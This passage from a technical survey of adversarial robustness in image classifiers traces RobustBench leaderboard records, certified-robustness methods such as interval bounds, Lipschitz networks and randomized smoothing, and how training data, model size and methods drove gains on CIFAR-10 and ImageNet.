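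CIFAR-100 improved least by the halving measure. Its best model still misclassifies 57.34% of the test images under attack, a higher error rate than Mądry and colleagues' network had on CIFAR-10 in 2018.

These comparisons are rough because the starting points rest on very few models. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet have one entry each from 2019, and the l2 table has two. A single stronger model from that year would have shrunk the measured gain. The 2018 starting point on CIFAR-10 has the same weakness, which affects the result considerably. The share of the gain made by 2020 is 74% when measured from 2018, but 55% when measured from 2019 to 2023.

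### No entries after 2024

The records end in 2024 because the leaderboards have no later entries. RobustBench's April 2026 CIFAR-10 table lists 98 defended models: 1 from 2018, 18 from 2019, 25 from 2020, 23 from 2021, 17 from 2022, 4 from 2023 and 10 from 2024. The CIFAR-100 table from the same month and the l2 and ImageNet lists from May 2026 also have no models from after 2024.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) gathered all 186 defended models from the four tables to measure how much clean accuracy they lose. Bunzel notes that the most recent model in RobustBench is from 2024. The paper ranks models by the AutoAttack column, which puts a MeanSparse network first on every table, but MeanSparse leads none of them in the best-known column. On ImageNet, for example, its score falls from 62.12% in the AutoAttack column to 58.92% in the best-known column, below the 59.56% of the Swin-L network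 from February 2023.

Most entries did not come close to the record, even in the busy years, so the record depends on a handful of large projects. Of the 79 CIFAR-10 models from 2020 or later, 44 score below the 59.53% that Carmon and colleagues' network reached in 2019. Half of all 98 models score 57.09% or less. Many of these models had other aims, such as faster training or a smaller network, and many used no extra data, so a low score doesn't mean that the work failed.

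Submission is voluntary, and the 98 models were always a small sample of the work on adversarial robustness. The RobustBench site put the number of papers on the subject at more than 2,000 around the end of 2020, and the project's later documentation puts it at more than 3,000. A year with no entries could mean that researchers stopped improving their models or that they stopped submitting them.

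Research has continued, and it still relies on the leaderboard's tools. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports AutoAttack scores for add-on modules that developers can insert into an existing network, and describes AutoAttack as widely considered the most reliable evaluation. One rival method in its comparison, also published in 2026, scores 48.10% on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-34-10, the same design Mądry and colleagues used to score 44.04%. A score of 48.10% would rank 77th in the April 2026 table. Researchers doing this kind of work test whether a module helps a fixed network that they have the resources to train, which may be sensible to study but won't set a new record.

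Researchers also use the leaderboard as a source of models. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) evaluated 17 robust ImageNet classifiers that RobustBench distributes, along with the four classifiers used to generate the paper's test images, two of which are also on the leaderboard.

### Higher scores that RobustBench does not list

At least one published result beats the 2024 record under the leaderboard's standard attack. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 AAAI conference paper by Wu, Song and colleagues, reported 74.97% on CIFAR-10, though its main results table prints 74.94%. Vision transformers split an image into small patches and learn how the patches relate to one another. Earlier ones had trailed WideResNets on small images. Wu and colleagues trained theirs adversarially on a mix of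 real and generated images, making 10,000 passes over the data for the largest CIFAR-10 model.

| Test | Best known score on RobustBench | Wu and colleagues | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 73.71% | 74.97% | 1.26 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 84.97% | 86.06% | 1.09 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 42.66% | 44.07% | 1.41 |

Wu and colleagues ran AutoAttack themselves after converting the trained models from one software library to another, and RobustBench's maintainers have not listed the models. There is still some reason to trust the numbers, because the network is a standard design with no component that would block gradients, and the large corrections on RobustBench have been to results for models with unusual components.

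A smaller worry is that Wu and colleagues compared training settings by their accuracy on the test images, and trained on every training image with none set aside for validation. This can favour settings that happen to suit the test set. The two parameters they tuned under AutoAttack changed the score by less than a point, though. The share of generated images in the training mix had a much larger effect, with accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack ranging from 56.85% with none to 73.77% with 90%. But shares of 80%, 90% and 100% gave results within 0.3 points of one another, so choosing among them on the test images could have gained little. The final rise, from 71.31% to 74.97%, came from a bigger model and longer training.

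If the result holds, the CIFAR-10 record rose by 30.93 points from 2018 to 2025, or 4.4 points a year, and robust error halved 1.16 times. The slow pace since 2020 would continue at about 1.8 points a year. The apparent standstill after 2024 would partly reflect which results reached the leaderboard.

Wang (2026), in the June 2026 preprint *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, claims an even higher figure on much weaker grounds. Wang replaces the last layer of an existing robust network with one that measures how close an image's internal features are to a typical example of each class. Some of those typical examples come from the batch of images the network is classifying. The change raised the robust accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' network, the strongest CIFAR-10 baseline in the paper, from 74.1% to 76.4%.

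Neither number is comparable to the leaderboard's. Wang acknowledges that the new layer masks gradients and makes the output change abruptly, and therefore designed a special test. It creates adversarial examples on two smoother substitutes for the model, tries them on the real one, and also runs Square Attack. The unmodified network scored 74.1% on this test, but RobustBench lists it at 73.71%, so the test probably misses some adversarial examples that AutoAttack finds.

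The 2.3-point gain is also about as large as AutoAttack's error on MeanSparse, another addition to a finished network that interfered with gradients. Outsiders would need to attack Wang's model before it could count as a record. Wang deserves credit for raising the problem and attempting a tailored evaluation, unlike many earlier developers.

The current verified record appears to be 73.71%, set in 2024. A credible but unverified result is higher, at 74.97%. The latest full count of the leaderboard's models is Bunzel's, from July 2026.

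### Whether this is the longest-running safety series

The CIFAR-10 table covers models from 2018 to 2024, but the leaderboard is younger than its oldest entries, so calling it the longest-running record in machine learning safety, as people sometimes do, needs qualifying. Croce and colleagues first posted the RobustBench paper in October 2020. An early version of the site, from about the end of that year, already listed 45 defended CIFAR-10 models dating back to 2018. The site described the tables as a "continuously updated fork" of a leaderboard for AutoAttack, which was also new in 2020.

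The 44.04% for 2018 was measured later, because the attack used to measure it did not yet exist that year. The RobustBench paper appeared in the same month as Gowal and colleagues' 65.87% result, so about three quarters of the gain came before the public could follow it on the leaderboard. As a live public record, the leaderboard covers four years of entries and the last 7.84 points of the gain.

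Scoring old models retroactively has the large advantage of putting every year's models through the same test. A table compiled at the time from developers' own claims would have ranked thermometer encoding, which masks its gradient, far above Mądry and colleagues' network. But retroactive scoring covers only models that developers kept and shared, and only the kinds of defence that RobustBench accepts, which may partly explain why 2018 has a single entry.

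The reconstructed scores have been stable. Of the 44 defended models that can be compared between the early table and the one from April 2026, 42 have identical scores and one differs by 0.03 points. The only substantial change is the correction to the k-winners-take-all network's score. Some of this stability may reflect a lack of interest in attacking mid-table models, but Mądry and colleagues' network has had plenty of attention and has kept its 44.04%.

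The closest rival to the adversarial leaderboard is the table for common corruptions on the same website, RobustBench. Common corruptions are ordinary image faults, such as fog, blur or sensor noise, that involve no attacker. The ImageNet table includes AlexNet, a network from 2012, at 21.12% accuracy. The best entry, a transformer from April 2022, has 67.55%. If retroactive scores count for adversarial robustness, they should count here too, and the corruption series then spans ten years, compared with six for the adversarial series.

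AlexNet is a poor starting point, however, because its developers weren't trying to make it robust. The oldest models in that table that were built to be robust are from a 2019 conference paper, and the best of them scores 45.76%. Counted from that paper, the series covers only three years. In May 2022 the maintainers discovered that they had been resizing and cropping images that were already the right size, and fixing this swapped the top two entries.

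Out-of-distribution detection, the task of noticing that an input is unlike the training data, is another long-standing safety problem with its own benchmarks, so any claim to be the longest-running series would have to be checked against those too. RobustBench can reasonably make a narrower claim, that one of its tables covers six years of purpose-built defences, all tested on the same images with the same perturbation budget and standard attack. No other table on its site covers as long a run of such models.

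## Guaranteed robustness: what the certified tables show

Unlike a score on RobustBench, a certified score cannot fall when someone devises a stronger attack, provided the proof is correct. A second public leaderboard collects the highest certified accuracies that papers report, and some of its tests use the same images and perturbation limits as RobustBench. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 per colour value, the highest certified accuracy is 41.78%, while the best network on RobustBench has 73.71% accuracy under attack.

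Researchers obtain guarantees in three main ways. They calculate how far each layer's output can move, build networks whose output can change only slowly as the image changes, or classify many copies of the image with random noise added and take the most common answer.

### Bounding every layer

The simplest calculation is interval bound propagation. It starts from the range each colour value can take under attack and works out the range each layer can produce. *CTBench* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark of methods for training certifiable networks, illustrates it with a toy network that has two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and outputs 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂). ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero.

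1. The sum of the two inputs lies between −2 and 2.
2. After the ReLU, the value lies between 0 and 2.
3. Subtracting that value from 2 gives an output between 0 and 2.

So the output can never be negative, whatever inputs an attacker picks. For a classifier, an image counts as certified if the same calculation shows that the correct class must outscore every other class.

Intervals take little computation, but they lose information. Suppose two neurons both compute x₁ + x₂ and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent and gives a range from −4 to 4. These errors grow exponentially with network depth.

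Convex relaxation gives tighter bounds because it encloses the possible outputs of each ReLU in a region with straight edges, which lets it track how neurons vary together. Branch and bound goes further by splitting the problem in two when a ReLU's input could be either positive or negative. It bounds each case separately and continues until it finds a proof or a counterexample. With unlimited time it always gives the right answer, but the worst-case time grows exponentially with network size. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, allowed up to 600 seconds per image.

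These methods rarely succeed on a network that nobody trained with proofs in mind, so researchers also change the training. Certified training replaces the loss on attacked images, which can be lower than the true worst case, with a loss computed from the bounds, which cannot. Oddly, the loosest bounds have worked best for this purpose, because tighter ones give a loss that changes more abruptly and is harder to minimise. Many of the strongest recent methods mix the two kinds of loss. One of them, MTL-IBP, uses a weight τ between 0 and 1:

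$$L = (1-\tau)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \tau\,L_{\text{interval}}$$

### Networks that can change only slowly

A network has a Lipschitz constant of L if its output never moves by more than L times the distance its input moves. A known constant gives a proof almost for free. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on such networks, give the l2 radius within which the predicted class cannot change:

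$$\text{radius} = \frac{\text{top score} - \text{second score}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

The factor √2 accounts for an attacker who lowers the top score and raises the second one at the same time. If L is 1 and the top score leads by 0.34, the radius is 0.24. The calculation needs one run of the network.

A large lead for the top score doesn't guarantee robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant is known. For one CIFAR-10 image, Brau and colleagues compared an ordinary network, whose top score led by 10.2, with a network whose constant was 1. The ordinary network lost its entire lead within a distance of about 0.07, while the other had a guaranteed radius of about 0.24.

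The constants of successive layers multiply to give an upper limit for the whole network, so developers control the constant layer by layer. If every layer has a constant of 1, the network's constant is at most 1. A layer can achieve this with an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects its input without stretching it. Limiting the constant rules out some popular designs, including standard attention, the central operation in transformers, which has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

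The same approach works for l-infinity budgets if the network has suitable neurons. In an l-infinity distance network, each neuron outputs the largest difference between its inputs and a stored list of values. If each input changes by at most 8/255, so does the neuron's output. To certify an image at a budget of 8/255, the top score must therefore lead the second-highest by more than 16/255, or about 0.063. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) introduced SortNet, which generalises this design.

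### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, however large. The system makes many copies of an image, adds separate random Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. The guarantee applies to this vote, not to the underlying network.

In 2019, Salman, Yang and colleagues, in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, built on a formula that Cohen and colleagues had recently proved for the l2 radius of the guarantee:

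$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the probability that the classifier assigns a noisy copy to the most likely class, and p_B is the same probability for the second most likely class. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.99 becomes about 2.33.

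Suppose the noise is 0.5 and the winning class has a probability of at least 0.99. The runner-up then has a probability of at most 0.01. These bounds convert to 2.33 and −2.33, so the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16.

The formula has a geometric explanation. An attacker who moves the image by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. In the worst case, all the copies that get the winning class lie on one side of a flat boundary, and the attacker pushes straight towards it. With the numbers above, the winning class's share falls from 99% to about 91% when the image moves by 0.5, and to about 63% when it moves by 1.0. The share reaches 50% at 1.16, and another class could win the vote only beyond that point. If the copies are arranged in any other way, the share falls more slowly.

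The system cannot compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so it estimates p_A from a sample and uses a cautious lower limit. Salman and colleagues accepted a 0.1% chance of wrongly certifying an image, and the leaderboard requires a confidence of at least 99.9%. Sampling also caps the certified radius. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies of an image get the same class, the lower limit on p_A is about 0.99993, so noise of 0.5 can certify a radius of at most about 1.9. More noise raises this cap but makes images harder to recognise, which lowers accuracy at small radii.

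Brau and colleagues point out that smoothing is closely related to the Lipschitz approach. Converting the winning class's share of the vote into standard deviations gives a value that changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance the image moves. Smoothing takes more computation, because it needs a separate run for every noisy copy of an image, while a Lipschitz network needs only one run per image. Salman and colleagues therefore certified only 500 ImageNet images.

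### The certified record

The table below sets the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 beside RobustBench's record for the same year.

| Year | Best certified accuracy | Method | Best known accuracy under attack | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 21.78% | Convex relaxation | 44.04% | 22.26 |
| 2019 | 32.04% | Interval bounds | 59.53% | 27.49 |
| 2020 | 33.38% | Interval bounds and linear relaxation | 65.87% | 32.49 |
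| 2021 | 35.42% | l-infinity distance network | 66.56% | 31.14 |
| 2022 | 40.39% | SortNet | 66.56% | 26.17 |
| 2023 | 41.78% | SortNet with generated images | 71.07% | 29.29 |
| 2024 | no new record | | 73.71% | 31.93 |

The certified record rose by exactly 20 points between 2018 and 2023, with about half of the gain coming in 2019. Over the same five years, the record under attack rose by 27.03 points. The difference is larger when measured in halvings of error, with 0.43 halvings for certified error and 0.95 for error under attack. The current certified record is still below the 44.04% accuracy that Mądry and colleagues' 2018 network keeps under attack.

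Lipschitz networks have held the record since 2021. The latest entry comes from *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023), which added images from a generative model to SortNet's training data.

The other tests have different histories. The table below gives the earliest and best entries as the leaderboard stood in September 2025.

| Test | Earliest entry | Best entry | Year of best entry | Type of guarantee |
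|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 2/255 | 53.89% (2018) | 68.2% | 2019 | Probabilistic |
| CIFAR-10, l2 36/255 | 51.96% (2018) | 78.1% | 2024 | Deterministic |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.25 | 60% (2019) | 81% | 2019 | Probabilistic |
| CIFAR-10, l2 1.0 | 22% (2019) | 40% | 2019 | Probabilistic |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 1/255 | 28.6% (2019) | 38.2% | 2019 | Probabilistic |
| ImageNet, l2 1.0 | 39% (2019) | 67.0% | 2023 | Probabilistic |
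| ImageNet, l2 2.0 | 19% (2019) | 42.2% | 2023 | Probabilistic |

Four of these seven records date from 2019, all set by Salman and colleagues. Their main idea was to train the underlying network on adversarial examples made against the vote rather than against the network alone. At an l2 radius of 0.25, this raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from Cohen and colleagues' 61% to 73%. (The leaderboard gives Cohen's figure as 60%, read off a graph.) Pre-training on ImageNet and adding unlabelled images brought it to 81%.

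Their 68.2% at 2/255 follows from the l2 guarantee. Changing all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR image by 2/255 gives a change with an l2 length of about 0.435, so a certificate at that radius covers every change the 2/255 budget allows. The conversion works badly for larger budgets. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74, and Salman and colleagues' best networks certified only about 25% of images at a radius of 1.75. That is well below SortNet's score, which is why smoothing leads at 2/255 but not at 8/255.

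The conversion weakens the guarantees more on ImageNet because its images are larger. At the usual 224 by 224 pixels, changing every value by 1/255 gives an l2 length of about 1.52. The best certified accuracy at 1/255 is 38.2%, while the best network on RobustBench keeps 59.68% accuracy under attacks of up to 4/255.

The large ImageNet gains at l2 budgets came from diffusion models, image generators that learn to remove noise. In a smoothing system, a diffusion model cleans each noisy copy before passing it to an ordinary classifier. At a radius of 1.0, this approach raised the record from 45% in 2019 to 67.0% in 2023. It is weaker at larger radii. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains that the diffusion model can misjudge how much noise is present, so the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on.

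Deterministic methods are far behind on ImageNet, where their best entry is 14.20% at a radius of 1.0, but they have improved quickly at smaller budgets. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2024) reached 78.1% on CIFAR-10 at an l2 budget of 36/255, or about 0.14, up from 64.49% for the best deterministic result from 2022. Salman and colleagues' 81% at radius 0.25 is still better at this budget, because a certificate at that radius also covers every smaller change.

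### Newer claims and unequal comparisons

The leaderboard has no entries from after 2024, so it misses several recent claims. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scales a Lipschitz network to between one and two billion parameters. It reports the best deterministic results yet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a gain of up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks on ImageNet at a radius of 1. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) claims to beat the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 entries at l2 radii of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, but does not claim to beat the methods that use diffusion models on ImageNet.

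Whether a paper can claim the best result depends on which earlier results it includes. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at an l2 radius of 0.75, higher than every method it compares against. But Salman and colleagues had reported 48% in 2019 without extra data and 52% with it. On ImageNet at a radius of 1.5, the 2026 paper reports 32.7%, while Salman and colleagues reported 38%. The newer method may have other strengths, such as its clean accuracy of 85.4% on CIFAR-10, but it didn't set a certified record at these radii.

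Even the record at 0.25 is open to dispute. Hu, Leino and colleagues list Salman and colleagues' best result there as 74.9% instead of 81%, which would put a 79.3% result from a diffusion-based method in first place.

*CTBench*, published at ICML in 2025, addressed the problem of inconsistent comparisons for l-infinity budgets. Mao and colleagues found that new papers usually copied rivals' scores from earlier papers to save computation, although the verification software and time limits differed. Settings were often poorly tuned, and some programs handled batch normalisation (a step that rescales a layer's values) incorrectly. The team implemented six certified training methods in one library, used the same seven-layer network and verifier for all of them, and tuned each one carefully.

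The table compares an interval-bound method from 2021 with MTL-IBP from 2024, before and after this treatment. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, and TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Test | Interval bounds, published | Interval bounds, retuned | MTL-IBP, published | MTL-IBP, retuned | MTL-IBP's lead, published | MTL-IBP's lead, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.10% | 93.80% | 93.62% | 93.90% | 0.52 | 0.10 |
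| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.97% | 35.28% | 35.44% | 35.41% | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 52.85% | 55.99% | 63.24% | 64.41% | 10.39 | 8.42 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 17.87% | 19.82% | 26.09% | 27.73% | 8.22 | 7.91 |

The newer method lost most of its advantage at large budgets but kept most of it at small ones, so three years of work on training methods did bring some improvement there. The ranking of other methods also changed. On TinyImageNet, a method from 2020 rose from 17.93% to 22.14% and overtook two methods from 2023.

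The methods also fail on many of the same images. At the larger MNIST budget, all six networks failed to certify the same 452 of the 10,000 digits. If their failures had been independent, they would have shared almost none. Mao and colleagues suggest that some images are inherently harder to certify, which would help explain why different training methods get such similar scores.

De Palma's 2026 results show why retuned baselines matter. The method trains a certifiable network to imitate the internal features of an adversarially trained one, and the paper reports a new state of the art for ReLU networks. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is 64.43%, up from 63.51% for the same method without imitation, but only 0.02 points above the retuned MTL-IBP's 64.41%. Clean accuracy is 81.59%, against 78.82% for MTL-IBP, so the method probably helps, but mostly on unaltered images.

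*CTBench* covers neither smoothing nor Lipschitz networks, so it leaves out the record holder at 8/255. Mao and colleagues suspect that comparisons between smoothing methods are just as uneven, since the smoothing papers also use different networks and settings. Other researchers have begun to use the library, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) built its method on it.

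Software errors are a separate risk. The leaderboard records what papers report, whereas RobustBench's maintainers run AutoAttack themselves. According to Brau and colleagues, Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the reference program for one family of Lipschitz networks. In one demonstration, the program certified a model on 98.42% of the MNIST test images even though adversarial examples existed within the certified budget. The usual method for estimating a Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below. If the program stops early, the estimate is too small, and dividing by it makes the certified radius too large. Hu, Leino and colleagues found that the public code for another type of Lipschitz layer did not keep its constant within the limit, and they worked out a correction after writing to its developers.

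### Why certified scores trail attacked scores

The gap of about 32 points at 8/255 is between two different networks. The gap may exist because proofs are too loose to confirm the robustness a network has, or because developers have to accept a weaker network to get one that can be proved robust.

De Palma's experiment helps to separate these explanations because it compares networks of the same seven-layer design trained both ways. The certified figures in this table cover the first 500 test images, and the others cover the whole test set.

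| CIFAR-10 budget | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| 2/255 | Certified, with imitation | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| 8/255 | Adversarial | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| 8/255 | Certified, with imitation | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |

The verifier could prove almost nothing about the adversarially trained networks within its time limit, although they did better than the others under attack. Mao and colleagues similarly got no certificates for the first ten images after allowing 1,000 seconds for each. Verifiers would likely prove just as little about the networks at the top of RobustBench, which are much larger.

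Certified training makes proofs possible, but at 8/255 it produces a less accurate network. Its accuracy under attack was 4.8 points lower than that of the adversarially trained network, and its clean accuracy was 23 points lower. Averaged over six training runs, its accuracy was 36.40% under attack and 35.05% certified, so its true robust accuracy lies within that 1.35-point range.

At 2/255, by contrast, attacks lowered the network's accuracy by only 2.6 points, while on average 6.2 points of its accuracy under attack had no proof.

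The gap also widens for Lipschitz networks as the budget grows. Hu, Leino and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 network, which has 87.0% clean accuracy, with both proofs and AutoAttack.

| l2 budget | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 78.1% | 82.3% | 4.2 |
| 72/255 | 66.6% | 76.4% | 9.8 |
| 108/255 | 53.5% | 69.6% | 16.1 |

Neither explanation accounts for the whole 32-point gap. In Mao and colleagues' tests at 8/255, which used the same small network design for both methods, the best accuracy under attack was 42.48% and the best certified accuracy was 35.41%, a difference of about 7 points. The rest of the gap appears when developers scale up. Adversarial training went from about 42% with the seven-layer network to 73.71% with a much larger one and 300 million generated images. Certified training at 8/255 has gained far less from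 larger networks and generated images, and the images added only 1.39 points to SortNet's score.

Limited capacity is one likely reason. Hu, Leino and colleagues found that Lipschitz networks fit even the CIFAR-10 training images poorly, because the constraint limits what they can learn however many parameters they have. Adding large constrained layers raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 70.0% to 75.6%, and better use of generated images added another 2.5 points. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks face a more basic limit at 8/255, where imitation improved clean accuracy but left certified accuracy almost unchanged.

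## What drove the gains: data, compute and training method

The CIFAR-10 record rose because researchers improved the training method, added training images, and used larger networks and more computation, often all in one paper. Readers can roughly separate these factors using RobustBench's notes on its entries. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Some models also trained on real photographs collected elsewhere, and others on images produced by a generative model. The leaderboard's extra-data column marks only the real photographs, so the leading network is listed as using no extra data, although it trained on 300 million generated images.

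The table gives the best score up to the end of each year under three rules about extra images.

| Year | No extra images of any kind | Generated images allowed, but no extra real ones | Anything allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 53.08% | 53.08% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 57.14% | 57.14% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 57.71% | 66.10% | 66.56% |
| 2022 | 58.04% | 66.10% | 66.56% |
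| 2023 | 58.04% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 58.09% | 73.71% | 73.71% |

Without extra images of any kind, the best score rose by 14.05 points in six years but by only about one point after 2020, while the overall record rose by about eight. The last step in the first column, from 58.04% to 58.09%, amounts to five test images. That gain is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.12 points that Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) found in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* when they trained one network design five times with the same settings.

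The figures in the first column are probably too low from 2021 onwards, because RobustBench does not list a network from *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) that reached 60.07% without extra images. The team used its own evaluation, which combines parts of AutoAttack with a further attack. RobustBench accepts this kind of evaluation for the team's other networks, where it gives scores 0.01 to 0.13 points lower than AutoAttack's, so the 60.07% is unlikely to be inflated. Including it would raise the gain after 2020 to 2.93 points, still much less than the overall gain.

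### Better training on the same images

Mądry and colleagues' 2018 network, a WideResNet-34-10, has about 46 million parameters. Later researchers kept using this design, so its scores show how much better training methods helped with the network nearly fixed. The best WideResNet-34-10 trained without extra images scored 53.08% on RobustBench in 2019, 56.17% in 2020, 56.94% in 2021 and 58.04% in 2022. Better methods therefore added 14 points to the 2018 network's score without a larger network, and most of that gain came by 2020.

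The 53.08% belongs to TRADES, a training loss that Zhang and colleagues proposed in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. Mądry and colleagues had trained their network to give the right label to the attacked image. TRADES uses both versions of each image:

$$L = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),\,y\big) + \beta\,\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

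Here f(x) is the list of probabilities the network gives to the classes for image x, y is the correct label, and CE is the cross-entropy loss on the unaltered image. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the probabilities move when the attacker adds the change δ, and it is zero if they do not move. The attacker looks for the allowed δ that moves them furthest.

In TRADES, β sets the weight on stability relative to clean accuracy. A higher β usually raises robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy. Wang et al. and Bartoldson et al. both used TRADES with β = 5.

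The TRADES network scored 9.04 points above Mądry and colleagues' network on the leaderboard, but the TRADES loss accounts for only a small part of that gap. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* compared TRADES with plain adversarial training, using the same network, training length and batch size for both. On a WideResNet-34-10, plain adversarial training scored 48.18% under AutoAttack and TRADES scored 49.33%. On the smaller ResNet-18, the scores were 44.28% and 46.98%. The leaderboard also tested the TRADES network with a slightly smaller perturbation budget, 0.031 instead of 8/255 (about 0.0314).

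Much of the remaining gap probably comes from when developers stop training. In 2020, Rice and colleagues found that robust accuracy, meaning accuracy under attack, starts to fall on the test images partway through adversarial training while it keeps rising on the training images. They called this robust overfitting. Wang and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 without any extra images for 400 epochs of 50,000 images each, and its robust accuracy fell from 54.37% at epoch 91 to 45.29% at the end.

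The remedy is early stopping, in which the developer checks the network on images held back from training and keeps the version that did best. With it, Rice and colleagues' plain adversarial training reached 53.42% on RobustBench, slightly above TRADES, though with a network twice as wide. Rebuffi and colleagues cite Rice and colleagues' finding that early stopping is an easier way to get gains similar to TRADES.

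Rebuffi and colleagues found a way to gain more from the same images by combining two techniques. One is data augmentation, which alters the training images so that the network rarely sees the same picture twice. The usual version pads an image and crops it at random, while CutMix replaces part of one image with part of another. The other technique, weight averaging, keeps a running average of the network's parameters:

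$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

With τ at 0.999, each training step moves the average 0.1% of the way toward the current parameters, so the average mostly reflects the last thousand or so steps. The developer tests and uses the averaged network.

Earlier researchers had tried CutMix in adversarial training and concluded that it did not help. Rebuffi and colleagues also found that, without weight averaging, its best result was roughly the same as that of random cropping. With averaging, a WideResNet-28-10 scored 57.50% with CutMix and 54.44% with random cropping. Averaging improved the cropping result by only 0.78 points.

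They explain why CutMix and averaging work well together by comparing snapshots of the network from a single training run. Without averaging, CutMix kept robust accuracy steady late in training, so the snapshots had almost the same total score, but they failed on different images. Of the 10,000 test images, each of three snapshots got about 888 wrong that the other two got right, and averaging combines their strengths. With random cropping, robust overfitting makes later snapshots worse, and the average includes them.

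MixUp, which blends two whole images, gained 0.91 points over cropping, while CutMix gained 3.06. Rebuffi and colleagues suspect that blending destroys fine detail that a robust network needs.

### Extra images, real and generated

Robust overfitting suggests that 50,000 images are too few for adversarial training. In 2019, Carmon and colleagues added unlabelled photographs from the 80 Million Tiny Images collection to the training data. An ordinary classifier predicted a label for each photograph, and adversarial training treated these labels as correct. Rebuffi and colleagues found that robust overfitting disappeared with 500,000 such images.

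Carmon and colleagues' network scored 6.45 points higher than TRADES in the same year, with fewer parameters (36 million against 46 million). Gowal and colleagues' 2020 paper allows a cleaner comparison because it has two entries with the same WideResNet-70-16 design. The entry trained without extra images scored 57.14%, and the one trained with extra real images scored 65.87%. This 8.73-point difference is larger than the gain from any single change to the training method after TRADES.

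Researchers then got almost the same benefit without any outside photographs. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), an earlier preprint by Rebuffi's team, added one million images from a diffusion model to the training data. Its WideResNet-70-16 reached 64.20% on RobustBench. Later that year, Gowal and colleagues' *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) used 100 million generated images and reached 66.10%. That was 8.96 points above the previous best result without outside data, and slightly above the 2020 result with real extra images.

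The generative models in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* learned only from the original training set, so it is not obvious why their images should help. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* argues that generated images are more varied than cropped or patched copies and fill in the space between the real ones. This cannot fully explain the benefit, because *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* found that even unrealistic images made from random Gaussian values improved robustness. Part of the benefit may come from making the training set harder to memorise.

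Wang and colleagues replaced the older diffusion model with a newer one, EDM, and kept almost the same training procedure. They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. The FID fell from 3.28 with the older model to 1.82 with EDM.

They then varied one setting at a time. All the networks in this table are WideResNet-28-10 except the one in the last row.

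| What changed | Before | After | Robust accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of generated images | None | 1 million | 54.37% to 63.35% | +8.98 |
| Number of generated images | 1 million | 50 million | 63.35% to 64.53% | +1.18 |
| Quality of 1 million images (FID) | 35.54 | 1.82 | 57.78% to 63.35% | +5.57 |
| Generator told which class to draw | No | Yes | 62.45% to 63.35% | +0.90 |
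| Length of training, with 20 million images | 400 epochs | 2,400 epochs | 63.69% to 67.31% | +3.62 |
| Images per training step, with 5 million images | 128 | 2,048 | 63.90% to 65.50% | +1.60 |
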